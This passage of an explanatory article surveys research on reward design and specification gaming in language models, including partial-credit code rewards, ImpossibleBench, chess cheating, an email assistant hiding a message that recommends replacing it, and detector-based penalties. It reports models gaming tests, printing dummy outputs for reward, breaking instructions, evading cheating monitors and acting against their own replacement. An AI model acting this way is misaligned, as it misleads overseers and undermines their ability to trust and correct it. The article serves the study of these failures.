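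KARL also moves the threshold for answering. Suppose a group has eight responses and the other seven are all attempts, each correct with probability p. Abstaining then earns +1 with probability (1 − p)⁷ and −1 otherwise, while answering earns +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. Answering has the higher expected reward when p is greater than (1 − p)⁷, which is true above about 20%, compared with 50% under the three-valued reward. KARL's higher accuracy may therefore come partly from a smaller penalty for mistakes and only partly from escaping the trap.

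### Part marks for programs

Language models also learn to write code by reinforcement learning. The reward usually comes from unit tests, which run a program on a given input and compare its output with the expected one. The standard reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. On a hard problem every attempt may score 0, so some trainers instead set the reward to the fraction of tests passed.

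*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward in four pairs of training runs, covering three models and two algorithms. Partial credit sped up early learning in the main experiment, but the advantage faded. By the end, the share of test problems solved in one attempt ranged from 0.3 percentage points higher with partial credit to 2.2 points lower. With 16 attempts per problem, partial credit was worse in every pair, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. Starting with partial credit and then switching to the all-or-nothing reward made almost no difference.

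A program that passes every test earns the most under either reward, but partial credit can mislead a model that has not yet written one. Li and colleagues examined 392 problems on which all 16 attempts had failed, and had another language model sort the failures. Some were near misses that needed a small repair, and others used a hopeless method, such as one too slow for large inputs. Of the 318 problems with both kinds of failure, 116 had a program with a hopeless method that passed more tests than the best near miss. In one case, a brute-force program that divided enormous numbers passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, while a program with the right method and a logical slip scored lower. Training on those attempts with partial credit makes the wrong method more common.

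Like the chess program's lead in material, the number of tests passed can rise while the goal gets no closer.

Partial credit causes more obvious trouble when a program can get it without attempting the problem. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model to write programs in Lua, a language it had seen little of in training. In two runs, the reward was 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. The model often announced a "draft" and submitted a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". On held-out problems from the same source, the models from these runs solved 13.3% and 15.6%, compared with 24.8% for a model trained with the standard reward. The gap was smaller on a second benchmark (18.6% and 20.2% against 23.0%). Two other runs with the standard reward scored 19.9% and 21.6% there, so part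 of that gap may be chance.

Suppose a real attempt solves the problem with probability p, crashes with probability c, and otherwise runs but gives a wrong answer. It is worth

p + 0.2(1 − p − c).

Printing "0" always scores 0.2, so an attempt has a higher expected score only when p, the chance of solving the problem, is greater than c/4, where c is the chance that the attempt crashes. If 60% of attempts crash, the model should try only problems that it solves more than 15% of the time. If attempts never crash, trying is always at least as good as printing "0". A model new to a programming language writes code that often crashes, so it has more reason to print "0" at the stage when the trainer hopes the 0.2 will help it learn.

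*SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses a more generous scale: 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error, 0.6 for printing anything, and the remaining 0.4 in proportion to the tests passed. Printing "0" then earns at least 0.6. An attempt that either passes every test or crashes with valid syntax earns more than that on average only if it succeeds more than half the time.

*RefineRL* (2026) gives less than proportional credit for incomplete work. Its reward is the square of the fraction of tests a program passes before its first failure, so a program that fails halfway through earns 0.25 instead of 0.5. A model choosing between that program and one that passes either every test or none should now choose the riskier one if it works more than 25% of the time, rather than 50%. Football's three points for a win were similarly meant to discourage teams from settling for a draw.

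### Tests that no honest program can pass

A model may also face a task with no correct solution. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built such tasks from two benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of bugs from real software projects. They changed a test so that it contradicted the task description, or added a test that contradicted another one. They instructed models to follow the description, to stop if the tests were flawed, and not to change the tests. Any model whose program passed must therefore have broken the instructions, for example by writing code that treated the tested input as a special case.

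OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a single altered test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with a single altered test, it passed only 2.9%. A year later, *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reported pass rates on the LiveCodeBench tasks for Anthropic's newer Claude models: 21.7% for Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5.

The wording of the prompt had a large effect on cheating in the simpler tasks. When Zhong and colleagues told GPT-5 to follow the description and also pass all the tests, it cheated on 92% of the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks. With the strict instructions, it cheated on 1%. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from above 85% to 33%. The first prompt asks for two things that cannot both be done, so the contradictory request accounts for some of the 92%. On SWE-bench, a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate only from 54%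 to 66%.

Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. On average, giving the models several tries with feedback raised honest success from 80% to 83% and cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%.

### A way out

Zhong and colleagues then let models end a task by submitting a phrase that flags it for a person. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option slightly lowered scores on the original tasks, presumably because models sometimes gave up on a solvable one, as a Go program may resign a game it could have won.

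An exit like this gives a model an alternative to cheating but does not remove the reason to cheat. The benchmark counts only a pass as a success, so a flag scores the same as a failure. If a pass earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0, a model that could cheat successfully would still do better by cheating. Zhong and colleagues were testing finished models, so no reward was at stake. The large fall in GPT-5's cheating rate suggests that many of its cheats happened because it had no obvious alternative except to keep failing. Its rate was still 9% with the exit available, so an alternative is not always enough to prevent cheating.

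To remove the incentive to cheat, a trainer could reward flags, but if a flag earned 0.5, a model would also flag honest tasks that it had less than a 50% chance of solving. A penalty for cheating avoids this. Suppose a pass earns 1, an honest failure or a flag earns 0, and a detected cheat earns −k. A cheat that escapes detection with probability u has an expected reward of u − k(1 − u), which is positive only when u is greater than k/(1 + k), the same formula as for a wrong answer. The penalty doesn't change the reward for honest attempts, as long as the detector doesn't classify honest programs as cheats.

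The difficulty is detecting the cheating. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models read records of successful cheating. The Claude models caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where the cheating models sometimes gave plausible excuses such as compatibility with older software. At a detection rate of 50%, a penalty slightly above 1 would in theory be enough to deter cheating. But during training the model could learn the kinds of cheating that the detector misses, which would lower the detection rate.

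### Told to win at chess

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told language models to win at chess against an engine far too strong for them to beat. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, often tried to cheat without encouragement. Earlier models usually did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

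An instruction to win makes the task a must-win game, though the researchers don't analyse it in terms of draw values. An honest win is almost impossible, so even an unreliable cheat is more likely to satisfy the instruction as written. A person given the same instruction would probably assume that the rules of chess still applied. The cheating shows that the models did not reliably infer this or act on it.

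### Eight settings

One board game is a narrow test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want.

In a data-entry task, one of the files describing the work is empty, and the scoring program accepts any answer in the right format. This is another test that penalises abstention, since a model scores well if it invents an answer but not if it leaves the answer out. In a sales task, the model can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Two coding tasks, one easy and one hard, resemble ImpossibleBench. A customer-service model can send its feedback link only to friendly customers, and an email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing it. The last two settings are multiple-choice questions. In one,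 the prompt reveals that a wrong answer will get the most points. In the other, the model chooses between a harmful action with a high reward and a harmless one with a low reward.

Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4, from xAI, did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. Rates were highest in the easy coding task, the sales task and the multiple-choice question with the revealed score, though the order of the settings varied between models. These comparisons cover models released in 2025.

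Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models to test whether training for reasoning contributes to specification gaming. In each pair, the developer had made the second model by giving the first further training, which included reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The second model gamed the specification more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Much of the training used coding and mathematics problems, so the models may have learned some of this behaviour from flawed tests.

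The comparison can't establish that, because the researchers had no access to the training data. Some earlier models also made too little progress on complicated tasks such as data entry to have a chance to cheat, so a rise in cheating can reflect greater skill, a greater tendency to cheat, or both.

Longer reasoning had a weaker effect. All six models in that test gamed the specification more often at high effort than at low, but for three of them the margins of error overlapped. The two Claude models gamed it as often or more often with no reasoning. Each model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced the behaviour.

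### What instructions can and can't do

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also gave models an honest way to opt out in the three settings where the task was impossible. This greatly reduced gaming by the models from OpenAI and xAI, but gaming by the others stayed the same or rose slightly. In data entry, permission to skip the empty file cut the gaming rate to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. Permission to stop helped less in the coding tasks, possibly because stopping meant submitting nothing, while skipping a file still let the model finish the rest of its work.

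Naming the forbidden shortcut reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It nearly eliminated gaming in the sales task, but the effect was again smaller in the coding tasks. Developers can write such an instruction only for a shortcut they have thought of. Tom Murphy, for example, could have blacklisted the Start button in Tetris only because he knew his program might press it.

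Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested broader instructions on 22 models and 23 cybersecurity puzzles. With no warning, models tried to cheat on 33.0% of tasks. The rate fell to 18.6% when they were told to solve the puzzles legitimately, and to 8.5% with the strictest instructions, which listed the banned behaviour and warned that a correct answer obtained that way would count as a failure.

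Besides offering an alternative, that last prompt warned that a detected cheat would earn nothing. Honest solutions rose from 132 with no warning to 174 with the strictest one, so the models could solve some of the puzzles on which they had cheated. Eight models still passed at least one puzzle by cheating. They may not have believed the warning, or habits from training may have outweighed it, but the experiment can't show which.
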